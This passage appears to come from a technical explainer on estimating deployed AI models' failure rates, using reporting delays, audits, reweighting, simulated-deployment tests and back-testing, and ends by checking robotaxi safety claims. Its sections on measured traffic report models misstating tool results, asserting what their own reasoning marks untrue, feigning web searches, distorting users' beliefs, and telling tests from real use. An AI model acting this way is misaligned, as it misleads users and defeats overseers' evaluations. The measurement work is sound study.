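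The 95% interval for the unseen rate is about 6.0 to 10.0. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 57 agent failures, because agent tasks are 30% of the sample but 80% of unseen use. Examining 10 million tasks of each type would narrow the interval to about 6.5 to 9.5.

The developer also needs to know the mix of tasks in the use it can't see, for example from deployers' monthly statements. If agent tasks were 70% of that use instead of 80%, the estimate would be 7.25. If deployers also do work that never occurs in the app, such as processing scanned documents overnight, reweighting can't estimate its failure rate.

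Real rates can differ even more between types of use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations in Anthropic's consumer app for "disempowerment potential", the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They rated it moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. The rates in Anthropic's summary of the study imply an average of at most 1.9%. A company that offers relationship advice through the API should therefore expect at least four times the average rate.

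However, the topic shares in that summary can't serve as weights. The five most common topics alone add up to about 135%, presumably because one conversation can have several topics. To reweight, the developer has to assign each task to exactly one type.

### When one task type has several failure rates

Reweighting assumes that tasks of the same type fail equally often wherever they run. A deployer can make this assumption false by giving the model different tools, such as write access to an accounting system, or by writing a prompt that discourages the model from asking questions. If agent tasks failed 50% more often at deployers than in the developer's app, the unseen rate would be 11.8 instead of 8.0.

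Pan and colleagues set a stricter standard, which calls for measured results for the exact configuration in use and new tests of the affected parts whenever a prompt, tool or policy changes. Few developers could do this for every deployer, but a reweighted rate is still a useful first estimate, especially for deployers that refuse an audit.

The failure rate also depends on how people use the model. OpenAI has found that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows longer. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but give an answer that violates its safeguards many messages later. Long and short chats should therefore be separate types. If short chats fail once per million tasks and long ones 6 times, the app's chat rate would be 2.0 per million with 80% short chats, but 3.5 per million at a companion service where half of the chats are long.

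Splitting the types further makes the assumption more plausible but leaves fewer failures in each type. The developer can check whether it has split them enough by comparing the reweighted rate with the rate from an audit at a few deployers. Even if the overall rates agree, the rates for individual deployers may not. For example, the coding agent compared earlier failed 30 times per million tasks, more than three times the average for agent tasks here.

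### What developers have measured in their own traffic

Because Anthropic limits who may read conversations, it uses a tool, originally called Clio, that lets AI models read them instead. Sharma and colleagues used it in four steps:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each form of disempowerment potential.
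3. The larger model wrote a short description of the behaviour in each conversation.
4. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group without quoting anyone verbatim.

In *Clio* (2024), the researchers saw the summaries and counts but not the conversations. The paper reports that the tool recovered the mix of topics in an artificial dataset with 94% accuracy in an early test. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no groups containing private data.

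Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations from one week of December 2025, or about 1 in 1,300. The rates for value judgments and actions were about 1 in 2,100 and 1 in 6,000. These rates average over several models, since only about 60% of the conversations used Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also measure the potential for harm. Signs that a user had actually adopted distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations. This is probably an underestimate, because users may not notice or may never return to say so.

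Classifier errors could change these rates in either direction. The first step kept almost 90% of relevant conversations, so correcting for the losses would raise the 0.076% rate to about 0.084%. In the second step, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the model could still have rated some moderate cases as severe. Moderate cases of distorted beliefs are about five times as common as severe ones, so if the model misrated 5% of them as severe, the measured severe rate would be more than a quarter higher than the true one.

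In spring 2026, Anthropic (2026) let three outside research groups use the tool, now called Anthropic Insights, on roughly 250,000 conversations each. Results depended on how a researcher worded a question, and errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. The groups tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats with older ChatGPT models. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude traffic, where casual and creative use is less common.

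The tool is also unsuited to very rare failures. At 8 failures per million, 250,000 conversations would contain about two. To protect privacy, Anthropic drops any group below a minimum number of conversations or accounts, so those two failures would probably be missing from the results.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three kinds of sensitive use:

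| Possible signs of | Users active in a week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (users); suicidal thoughts or intent (messages) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These percentages measure how often users are in distress or attached to ChatGPT, not how often ChatGPT responds badly. They can serve as the exposure when estimating the rate of bad responses in these situations. The percentage of users is three to seven times the percentage of messages, although in the second row the two percentages also use different definitions.

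OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change such low figures. It has to accept some false alarms to detect a useful share of the relevant conversations. Clinicians who judged whether responses were desirable agreed only 71 to 77% of the time. Later figures may not be comparable with these as OpenAI refines its definitions.

User feedback can't replace a random sample, because the mix of conversations that users rate can change over time. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied the trend from late 2024 to late 2025 in conversations that users had rated. Disempowerment potential became more common in these conversations, but the cause is unclear. One possibility is that users complain less about basic errors as models improve. If 50 of 1,000 rated conversations have disempowerment potential and 500 of the others disappear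 because users have fewer basic errors to report, the share rises from 5% to 10% with no additional cases.

Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so a developer that looked for failures only among negative ratings would miss many of them. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method that searches for new kinds of failure by having a model study how users respond. This method should more easily find failures that annoy users than failures they welcome.

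### Whether tests predict failures in use

The simplest way to use a test is to multiply its failure rate by the expected volume of use, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does. That study ran 90 prompts many times each, for 9,000 responses per model, and gave every prompt equal weight. Users don't send all prompts equally often, so the result predicts failures in use only if the prompts are representative or the developer reweights them. The result also depends on what counts as a failure, for example whether gibberish does.

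Many safety tests are deliberately unrepresentative. OpenAI built its tests for emotional reliance and mental health around cases that its existing models handled poorly, and says their error rates don't represent average traffic. A developer might still hope that the failure rate in use falls by the same percentage as the failure rate on the test. OpenAI's figures for its October 2025 update of GPT-5 allow a rough check:

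| Area | Undesired responses in the test | Reduction in the test | Estimated reduction in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related | 73% → 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% → 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% → 3% | 94% | about 80% |

The tests correctly predicted improvement in all three areas. But in two of them, applying the reduction measured in the tests to the old rate would have given a new rate about a third of the actual one. The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI introduced other safeguards at the same time.

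*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more representative test at OpenAI. The researchers took conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the same grader examined real replies. The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

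The forecasts for GPT-5.4 varied widely in accuracy. The table shows two good ones and two bad ones, per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning marks as untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
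| Using the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Across several releases, Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts. For kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases and the usual test in 7. The usual test also greatly overestimated the drop in non-violent wrongdoing. The rate on the test fell from 7.7% to zero, which a formula fitted to three earlier models converted into a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000 replies. The actual rate fell only from 13.2 to 11.4.

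However, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. The team had also revised its forecasts after the release, though before looking at the results.

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own conversations and compared these with its real ones. The users and topics were the same, so any difference had to come from the simulation or chance. Mismatches between the simulation and the production system accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers mainly suspect a difference in how they generated the replies, which they have since corrected.

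This suggests that, when reweighting, differences in software and tools can matter more than differences in what users ask. But the old and new traffic both came from ChatGPT. The study excluded API, enterprise and Codex traffic, as well as conversations with attached files, so it would have missed most invoices.

Tools are hard to simulate because their results depend on files and systems that change. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees, a model simulated the tools' responses. At first, another model mistook the simulated session for the real one in 11.6% of pairs. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the simulating model had the original session, the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast based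 on simulated internal Codex traffic.

Researchers without access to private traffic can use public chats, but these are a weak substitute for records of models working with tools. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations, to forecast how often the models misbehave in ChatGPT. For three of the models, the average forecast was within a factor of about 3 of the actual rate. But it took a factor of 11 to cover 95% of forecasts, and errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely related to agents. A company that downloads a model to build an agent can therefore learn little about the agent's failure rate from public chats.

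### Adding a test to field data

A test can still improve an estimate if the developer gives it less weight than field data. Suppose the model failed 4 times in 1 million test tasks, and the audit of deployers' traffic found 48 failures in 6 million. If each test task counts as half a field task, the estimate is

(0.5 × 4 + 48) / (0.5 × 1 + 6) = 50 / 6.5 = 7.7 failures per million tasks

In Bayesian terms, the test provides a gamma prior with *a* = 2 and *b* = 0.5, and the audit updates it. Statisticians call a prior built from down-weighted earlier data a power prior. The updated 95% interval is 5.7 to 10.0, compared with 5.9 to 10.6 from the audit alone.

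The weight should reflect how well earlier tests predicted rates in use. Let *n* be the number of failures in the test and τ the typical relative error of past predictions, leaving out chance in the counts. The test's rate then has a relative variance of 1/*n* from chance plus τ² from the mismatch between test and use. A gamma prior with that variance corresponds to a weight of

*w* = 1 / (1 + *n*τ²)

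With 4 failures and a typical error of 50%, *w* is 1/(1 + 4 × 0.25), or one half. A larger test should get a smaller weight, because more test tasks reduce chance variation but not the mismatch.

| Test result | Weight from the formula | Combined rate | Combined rate if the weight stays at one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 failures in 1 million tasks | 50% | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| 40 in 10 million | 9% | 7.5 | 6.2 |
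| 400 in 100 million | 1% | 7.4 | 4.4 |

With a fixed weight, a developer could bring the estimate close to the test's rate of 4 just by running the test for longer. The formula prevents this by capping the test's weight at 1/τ² field failures, which is 4 in this example. When Williams and colleagues ran simulations using recent traffic, their estimates were off by a factor of 1.75 on average. With errors of that size, even an enormous simulation would count for only about two or three field failures.

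The test matters more when field data are scarce. Suppose a new version has handled 5 million tasks in its first month and the developer has received four reports. If 40% of the eventual reports have arrived and deployers report a quarter of all failures, the field data are equivalent to 5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.5 million fully observed tasks. The reports alone give an estimate of 8 failures per million tasks. Adding the test at half weight, which contributes 2 failures and 0.5 million tasks, lowers the estimate to (2 + 4)/(0.5 + 0.5) = 6.0. With so little field data, the choice of weight affects the result more than the reports do, so the developer should publish the estimate for several weights.

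The developer can also use the previous version's failure rate in the field as the prior, as in the Bayesian nowcast. If the new version's failure rate in tests is much higher, the developer could take that as a reason to release it more slowly.

### When tests and field data disagree

The test's rate of 4 per million is half the audit's 8, but chance could explain the difference. If the true rate were 8 per million, a test of 1 million tasks would find 4 or fewer failures about 10% of the time. Chance would not plausibly explain 40 failures in 10 million test tasks, which is 4.5 standard errors below the expected 80.

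If the failure rate in testing differs from the rate found by auditing field use, averaging the two would estimate neither. If the audit is sound, its rate is the better estimate for deployers, and the developer should find out why the test rate differs. It can run the current version on a sample of its own past tasks in the test environment, as Williams and colleagues did. If the simulated failure rate is lower than the real one, the test environment is causing the difference. If the two rates match, the developer can run the same version on the test tasks. The failure rate will be lower there if those tasks are easier than real ones.

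If the test has always underestimated the failure rate by a similar factor, the developer can correct for that before choosing a weight. But three or four earlier versions are too few to estimate the factor reliably.

The model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to distinguish tests from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of sessions from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Simulated conversations were much harder to tell from real ones. These results do not show that recognising a test changed the failure rate.

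### When nobody has reported a failure

Some failures are so rare or so new that the developer has no reports of them. Mengesha and colleagues warn against treating missing data as evidence that no harm occurred. But if the developer knows how much use its reporting covers, it can still set an upper limit on the failure rate when there are no reports.

If the rate is λ per million tasks and the developer would learn of every failure, the chance of no reports in *T* million tasks is e^(−λ*T*). This falls to 5% when λ*T* is 3.0, which gives the rule of three:

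95% upper limit = 3 / *T*

Sheahan and Carroll calculate that a failure with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in their 100,000 conversations.

Suppose nobody has reported that the running example's model deleted a customer's accounts. From January to April it handled 150 million tasks, so the rule gives a limit of 3/150 = 0.02 deletions per million. But many reports about those months have yet to arrive, and deployers never report most failures:

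| What the developer allows for | Equivalent fully observed tasks (millions) | Upper limit per million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150 | 0.02 |
| Reports still to arrive | 88 | 0.034 |
| The same, and a reporting share of 25% | 22 | 0.14 |

Both corrections together make the limit about seven times higher. The 25% already averages over deployers that never report, so the developer shouldn't also remove their tasks. A single report would raise the limit from 0.14 to 0.22, because the chance of at most one report falls to 5% when 4.7 are expected.

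The reporting share is the weakest part of this calculation, because the developer measured it for failures in general. If deployers report 80% of account deletions because deletions are disruptive, the limit is 0.04. For a subtle failure that they report 5% of the time, the limit is 0.7. If nobody could notice the failure, the absence of reports sets no limit.

Clustered failures also weaken the limit. Suppose account deletions come in batches of ten, each at a single deployer that reports either all ten or none. The calculation then gives a limit of 0.14 batches per million tasks, or 1.4 deletions.

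An upper limit bounds the failure rate but doesn't give a best estimate of it. When forecasting, Williams and colleagues add half a failure to each count to avoid predicting a rate of exactly zero. Doing the same here would give 0.5/22, or about 0.02 deletions per million. This figure depends heavily on the added half, so the developer should report it together with the upper limit.

If reviewers audit 6 million randomly chosen tasks and find no deletions, the upper limit on the deletion rate is 0.5 per million, provided they would have recognised one. Combining this result with the absence of reports lowers the limit from 0.14 to about 0.11 per million.

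The limit is higher if reviewers need several examples before they recognise a new kind of failure. Williams and colleagues assumed that their search for new misbehaviour would reliably find only types with at least 10 cases among about 700,000 conversations. Allowing for up to ten such types, they could rule out new misbehaviour only if it occurred more than about 29 times per million, whereas the rule of three would have given a limit of 4.3. They could have missed a new failure as common as those in the running example, at 8 per million.

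## Stating the uncertainty and checking someone else's estimate

Every correction adds its own error to the final failure rate. In the running example, the developer divides 2.0 reports per million tasks by a reporting share of 25% to get 8 failures per million. When independent quantities are multiplied or divided, the squares of their relative errors approximately add up:

| Source of error | Calculation | Standard error | Part of the variance |
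|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered counts | 300 reports with a dispersion factor of 3: √(3/300) | 10% | 13% |
| Delay | Only 176 of the 300 have arrived | 8% | 8% |
| Reporting share | 12 of 48 audited failures had a report: √(0.75/12) | 25% | 79% |
| All three | √(0.10² + 0.08² + 0.25²) | 28% | 100% |

The 8% for delay is the extra error from having fewer reports. With 176 reports instead of 300, the error of the reported rate rises from 10% to √(3/176), or 13%, which is equivalent to combining the original 10% with an independent error of 8%.

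A rate can't be negative, so it is better to multiply and divide the estimate by a factor than to add and subtract a margin. For a 95% interval the factor is e^(1.96 × 0.281) = 1.734, which gives 4.6 to 13.9 failures per million tasks.

A developer that simply divided its 176 reports by 150 million tasks would get 1.2 per million. If it allowed only for Poisson variation, its interval would be 1.0 to 1.3. The true rate is six times the upper limit, although this interval looks far more precise.

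The audit alone gave a tighter range, 5.9 to 10.6, and the developer should use that range for the months the audit covers. The developer needs the wider interval for later months, when it has new reports but only an old estimate of the reporting share.

More auditing would narrow the interval most, since about four fifths of the variance comes from the reporting share. Doubling the audit to 12 million tasks would narrow the interval to 5.2 to 12.3, while knowing the rate of reported failures exactly would narrow it only to 4.9 to 13.1. The audit would have to cover about 23 million tasks for its error to be as small as that of the reports.

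The calculation assumes that the delay pattern is known, for example from an earlier version. If the developer had to estimate it from these four months, the delay error would be about 16% and the total error 31%. The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent. If all three always pushed the estimate in the same direction, they would add up to 43%, and the interval would be 3.4 to 18.6.

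### The same calculation as a simulation

A simulation avoids the approximations and is easier to extend:

1. Draw a number of reports from a negative binomial distribution with mean 176 and variance 3 × 176.
2. Divide it by 88 million, the number of tasks after adjusting for reports still to arrive.
3. Draw a reporting share from a beta distribution with parameters 12.5 and 36.5, which are the audit's 12 reported and 36 unreported failures plus a half each.
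4. Divide the result of step 2 by this share.
5. Repeat 10,000 times and discard the lowest and highest 2.5% of the results.

This gives roughly 4.8 to 14.6. The interval is slightly higher than the first because a small audit can badly underestimate the share, and dividing by a very small share gives a very high rate. To account for false reports, the developer can also draw the fraction of reports that are genuine.

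If the delay pattern is uncertain, steps 1 and 2 should simulate a whole reporting triangle and re-estimate the pattern each time. *The Negative Binomial Chain-Ladder* (Van Oirbeek, 2026) describes a procedure of this type for insurance claims.

Not every input can be estimated from the triangle, though. The chain ladder estimates a separate level for each month, so if a defect raises all of March's reports, the method treats the increase as a higher level for March and not as extra variation. Van Oirbeek simulated data in which each row had a shared disturbance, with a clustering parameter *k* of 10. The fitted *k* was always in the hundreds of thousands or higher, which would mean almost no clustering.

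Tying each month's level to its number of tasks makes this variation visible, but each month then provides only one observation. *What Paid Triangles Identify about Reserve Uncertainty* (Van Oirbeek, 2026) reports simulations with ten rows in which the middle 80% of the estimates spanned a factor of at least 4.7. The developer should therefore try several dispersion factors. In the running example the choice hardly matters, because factors from 1 to 5 give total errors from 26% to 30%.

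### Back-testing

A 95% interval should contain the true value about 95% of the time, but many published ones don't. *Why are different estimates of the effective reproductive number so different?* compares several teams' 95% intervals for the spread of COVID-19 in Germany with later, consolidated estimates. The share of intervals that contained the later value ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the team and on how recent the dates were.

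Back-testing measures this proportion, called coverage. The earlier test of the chain ladder on the data from the end of March was a back-test for a single date. To measure coverage, the analyst chooses many past dates, reruns the nowcast on each date's data and calculates

coverage = intervals that contained the final count / intervals issued

The developer needs to save a copy of its data every month for this. Deleting reports that arrived after the chosen date doesn't recreate the data as it stood then, because reviewers also remove duplicates and false reports later. In January 2022, for example, the German state of Bremen removed some COVID-19 hospitalisations from its records. Nowcasts made the day before were too high, and an analyst working from the cleaned records would not have seen why.

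*Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany* (Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) tested eight methods in real time and registered the evaluation criteria in advance. Almost all gave intervals that were too narrow. Most teams ignored delays of more than about 40 days, although the counts still rose by more than 3% after 70 days. The two methods with the best coverage based their intervals on their own past errors instead of a formula.

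*Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* (Johnson, Tang and colleagues, 2026) turned one of those two methods into a general tool. The tool completes the triangle with a chain ladder, repeats this for past dates, and uses the errors in those past estimates to set the width of the new interval. On the German data, its 95% intervals contained the final count 96% of the time. But the test included only reports that arrived within 40 days, so it couldn't reveal the problem with longer delays. While rebuilding the method, Johnson and colleagues also found a bug in the original code that had distorted its estimate of the spread.

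In his study of insurance triangles, Van Oirbeek back-tested several versions of the chain ladder on 452 portfolios of US insurers. The table shows the coverage of their 95% intervals:

| What the interval includes | Simulated data that fit the chain ladder | Real portfolios |
|---|---|---|
| Chance variation only | 62–68% | 28–32% |
| Chance variation and the error from estimating the pattern | 85–93% | 51–55% |

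Including the estimation error helped, but the intervals still failed on about half of the real portfolios. With one common version, actual payments fell below the interval for 44% of portfolios and above it for only 5%. Misses mostly on one side suggest that the estimate itself is biased, and widening the interval doesn't remove that bias. Van Oirbeek reproduced this pattern in simulations by letting claims decline in recent years, a change the chain ladder can't represent. A developer would face the equivalent problem if deployers began to report faster.

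Coverage alone can also mislead. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) points out that very wide intervals can contain every outcome without being informative, and that good average coverage can hide long periods of failure. The interval score, which Wolffram and colleagues also use, takes width into account:

score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome falls outside

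For a 95% interval, α is 0.05, so each unit of distance adds 40 points to the score, and lower scores are better. If 160 reports eventually arrive about April, an interval of 107 to 213 scores 106. An interval of 140 to 150 scores 10 + 40 × 10 = 410.

A developer will have only a few monthly intervals to test. Even if 12 out of 12 contained the final count, true coverage could be as low as 78%. Three or more misses in 12 would be strong evidence of a problem, because a sound 95% method would have that many only 2% of the time. These figures overstate the strength of the evidence, because neighbouring months share much of their data.

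Back-testing also checks only the number of reports, so a nowcast could predict every late report correctly even if three quarters of failures were never reported. To test the failure rate itself, the developer can predict the result of its next audit. For an audit of 6 million tasks, a rate of 8 per million with an error of 28% gives a prediction of about 26 to 89 failures. A count outside this range would mean the rate has changed or the interval was too narrow.

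### Predicting the number of future failures

The audit forecast is a prediction interval. It gives a range for a future count, while the interval of 4.6 to 13.9 gives a range for the underlying rate. A prediction interval has to allow for chance in the future as well as for error in the estimated rate. The simplest method, called plug-in, treats the estimated rate as exact and allows only for chance:

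| Tasks next month | Plug-in 95% interval for failures | Interval that includes the 28% error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3 to 14 | 2 to 16 |
| 100 million | 745 to 855 | about 460 to 1,390 |

The two intervals are similar for a small deployer, because most of the uncertainty comes from chance. For a large deployer, chance averages out but the error in the estimated rate does not, so the plug-in interval is much too narrow.

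More data don't necessarily solve this. Suppose a developer counts all failures in one quarter and uses that count to predict the next quarter's, with the same amount of use. If both counts follow a Poisson distribution with the same mean, they have the same variance, so the difference between them has twice the variance that the plug-in method allows for. The method's 95% interval will contain the next count only about 83% of the time. If use doubles in both quarters, the estimated failure rate becomes more precise, but the chance variation in the next quarter's observed rate shrinks in the same proportion, so coverage stays at about 83%.

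Tian, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting the Number of Future Events*, prove the corresponding result for products already in service. The plug-in method doesn't reach the promised coverage however many products there are. They recommend what they call the direct bootstrap for general use:

1. Fit a lifetime distribution to the failures so far and to the units still working.
2. Simulate a new data set from that distribution, with the same number of units and the same closing date.
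3. Fit the distribution again and calculate the probability that a working unit fails in the period of interest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times. Each probability implies a distribution for the number of future failures. Average these distributions and read the limits from the result.

Two of their examples show how much the correction can matter. The intervals are 90% ones, because each combines two one-sided 95% limits.

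| Data so far | Period predicted | Plug-in | Direct bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 failures among 10,000 products in 48 months | Next 12 months | 23 to 42 | 20 to 47 |
| 8 cracks among 20,000 heat-exchanger tubes in 3 years | Next 7 years | 138 to 180 | 28 to 4,343 |

The upper limit of 4,343, based on only eight cracks, is little use for ordering spare tubes. Tian and colleagues regard it mainly as a warning about how uncertain the forecast is. An alternative bootstrap, based on generalized pivotal quantities, gave an interval of 23 to 1,890 and had better coverage in simulations with few failures. A third method, calibration, uses simulated data to find the plug-in level that would have given the right coverage, for example 99% instead of 95%. This method failed on the heat-exchanger data.

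None of these intervals accounts for the possibility that the chosen lifetime distribution is wrong. For an AI model, they also don't account for version changes or for the developer's uncertainty about how many tasks the model will handle.

### Questions for someone else's failure rate

A reviewer usually receives a single number, perhaps with an interval. Lin and colleagues recommend starting from the claim that the number is supposed to support, instead of from the data that happen to exist. A count that is good enough to trigger an investigation may be useless for ranking two systems. The reviewer can then ask the following questions in order:

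| Question | Satisfactory answer | Sign that the step was skipped |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Which system and use does the claim cover? | A named version, period and type of deployment | The publisher quotes a rate from one product for all of them |
| 2. What is a failure? | A written rule that predates the count, with a test of whether reviewers agree | The count depends on an adjective such as "serious" |
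| 3. How much use was there? | Measured exposure for the same deployers and period | The rate falls when an update splits tasks into more requests |
| 4. Are the reports genuine and distinct? | Numbers of duplicate, refuted and unresolved reports | The number of failures equals the number of reports received |
| 5. Have late reports been added? | A reporting triangle and a completed count | The newest months always look best, then get worse in the next edition |
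| 6. How many failures go unreported? | An audit, with its raw counts | Deployers with the best monitoring have the highest rates |
| 7. What about deployers that sent nothing? | Statements of no failures, or a follow-up of a random sample | The publisher drops their tasks or assumes they had no failures |
| 8. What does the interval include? | The size and source of each error | With *n* reports, the interval is the estimate plus or minus about 2/√*n* of itself |
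| 9. How have past intervals performed? | Coverage and width, by date | Later counts miss the intervals mostly on one side |
| 10. Who can check the result? | An outsider with access to the records | Only the company that benefits has the data |

The eighth sign takes seconds to check. The naive interval of 1.0 to 1.3 came from 176 reports. Poisson variation alone gives ±2/√176, or ±15%, which accounts for the interval's whole width, so the interval includes no other source of uncertainty. Van Oirbeek suggests that insurers state with every interval how they treated estimation error, where each measure of extra variation came from, and under what conditions anyone has checked the coverage.

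The tenth question has no perfect answer because, as Lin and colleagues note, the operator of a system often has both the most complete data and an interest in the result. They recommend open methods, external audits and controlled access to the data rather than excluding the operator.

### Tesla's 380,000 miles

In July 2026, Tesla's AI chief said that the company's robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without supervision and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). The claim does fairly well on the first and third questions because it concerns one service, excludes supervised driving and gives the distance.

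The second question is the main difficulty, because "notable" could exclude almost any minor crash. The federal crash-reporting order already has a better definition, which covers most automated-vehicle crashes with more than $1,000 of expected damage. Tesla could say how many crashes met that definition during the 380,000 miles.

Later crashes show why the definition matters. Loynds (2026) reports in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* that the Cybercab, a different vehicle, had eight crashes in the two months after its launch. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that four happened in driverless service at no more than about 8 km/h. The two with reported injuries happened in high-speed tests with a test driver, so they would not belong in a count of unsupervised driving. A company could reasonably call all four low-speed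 crashes minor and still report zero notable incidents. None of these crashes contradict the July claim, which concerned an earlier period.

Duplicates can't inflate a count of zero, but late reports can raise it. The federal order allows monthly reporting of minor crashes, so someone who checked the public filings on 22 July could have missed minor crashes from that month. Underreporting is probably less of a problem for severe crashes, since Tesla's cars can transmit crash data automatically, but it could matter for light contact with a kerb or another car.

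The claim also needs an upper limit on the incident rate. If Tesla learned of every notable incident, the rule of three gives a limit of 3/0.38, or 7.9 incidents per million miles. The record is compatible with one incident every 127,000 miles. If Tesla learned of only 80% of them, the limit rises to 9.9 per million. Lin and colleagues say that showing a difference in severe outcomes takes hundreds of millions of miles, and 380,000 miles is less than half a percent of one hundred million.

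After 380,000 miles without an incident, a plug-in forecast for the next 380,000 miles would be zero incidents, with an interval from zero to zero. But even four incidents in those miles would not be convincing evidence that the system had become worse. If the rate had stayed the same, four incidents spread at random over the two periods would all fall in the second one time in 16.

Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). To check this comparison, the reviewer would have to ask whether both groups drove on similar roads and whether "serious" meant the same for both. The number of crashes matters too. If Waymo's cars had 5 crashes where human drivers would have had 100, chance alone could put the true reduction anywhere from 88% to 98%.

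Tesla's figures would support a narrower statement: in 380,000 unsupervised miles, the company knows of no incident that meets a stated definition, and if it learns of every such incident, the rate is below 7.9 per million miles with 95% confidence.
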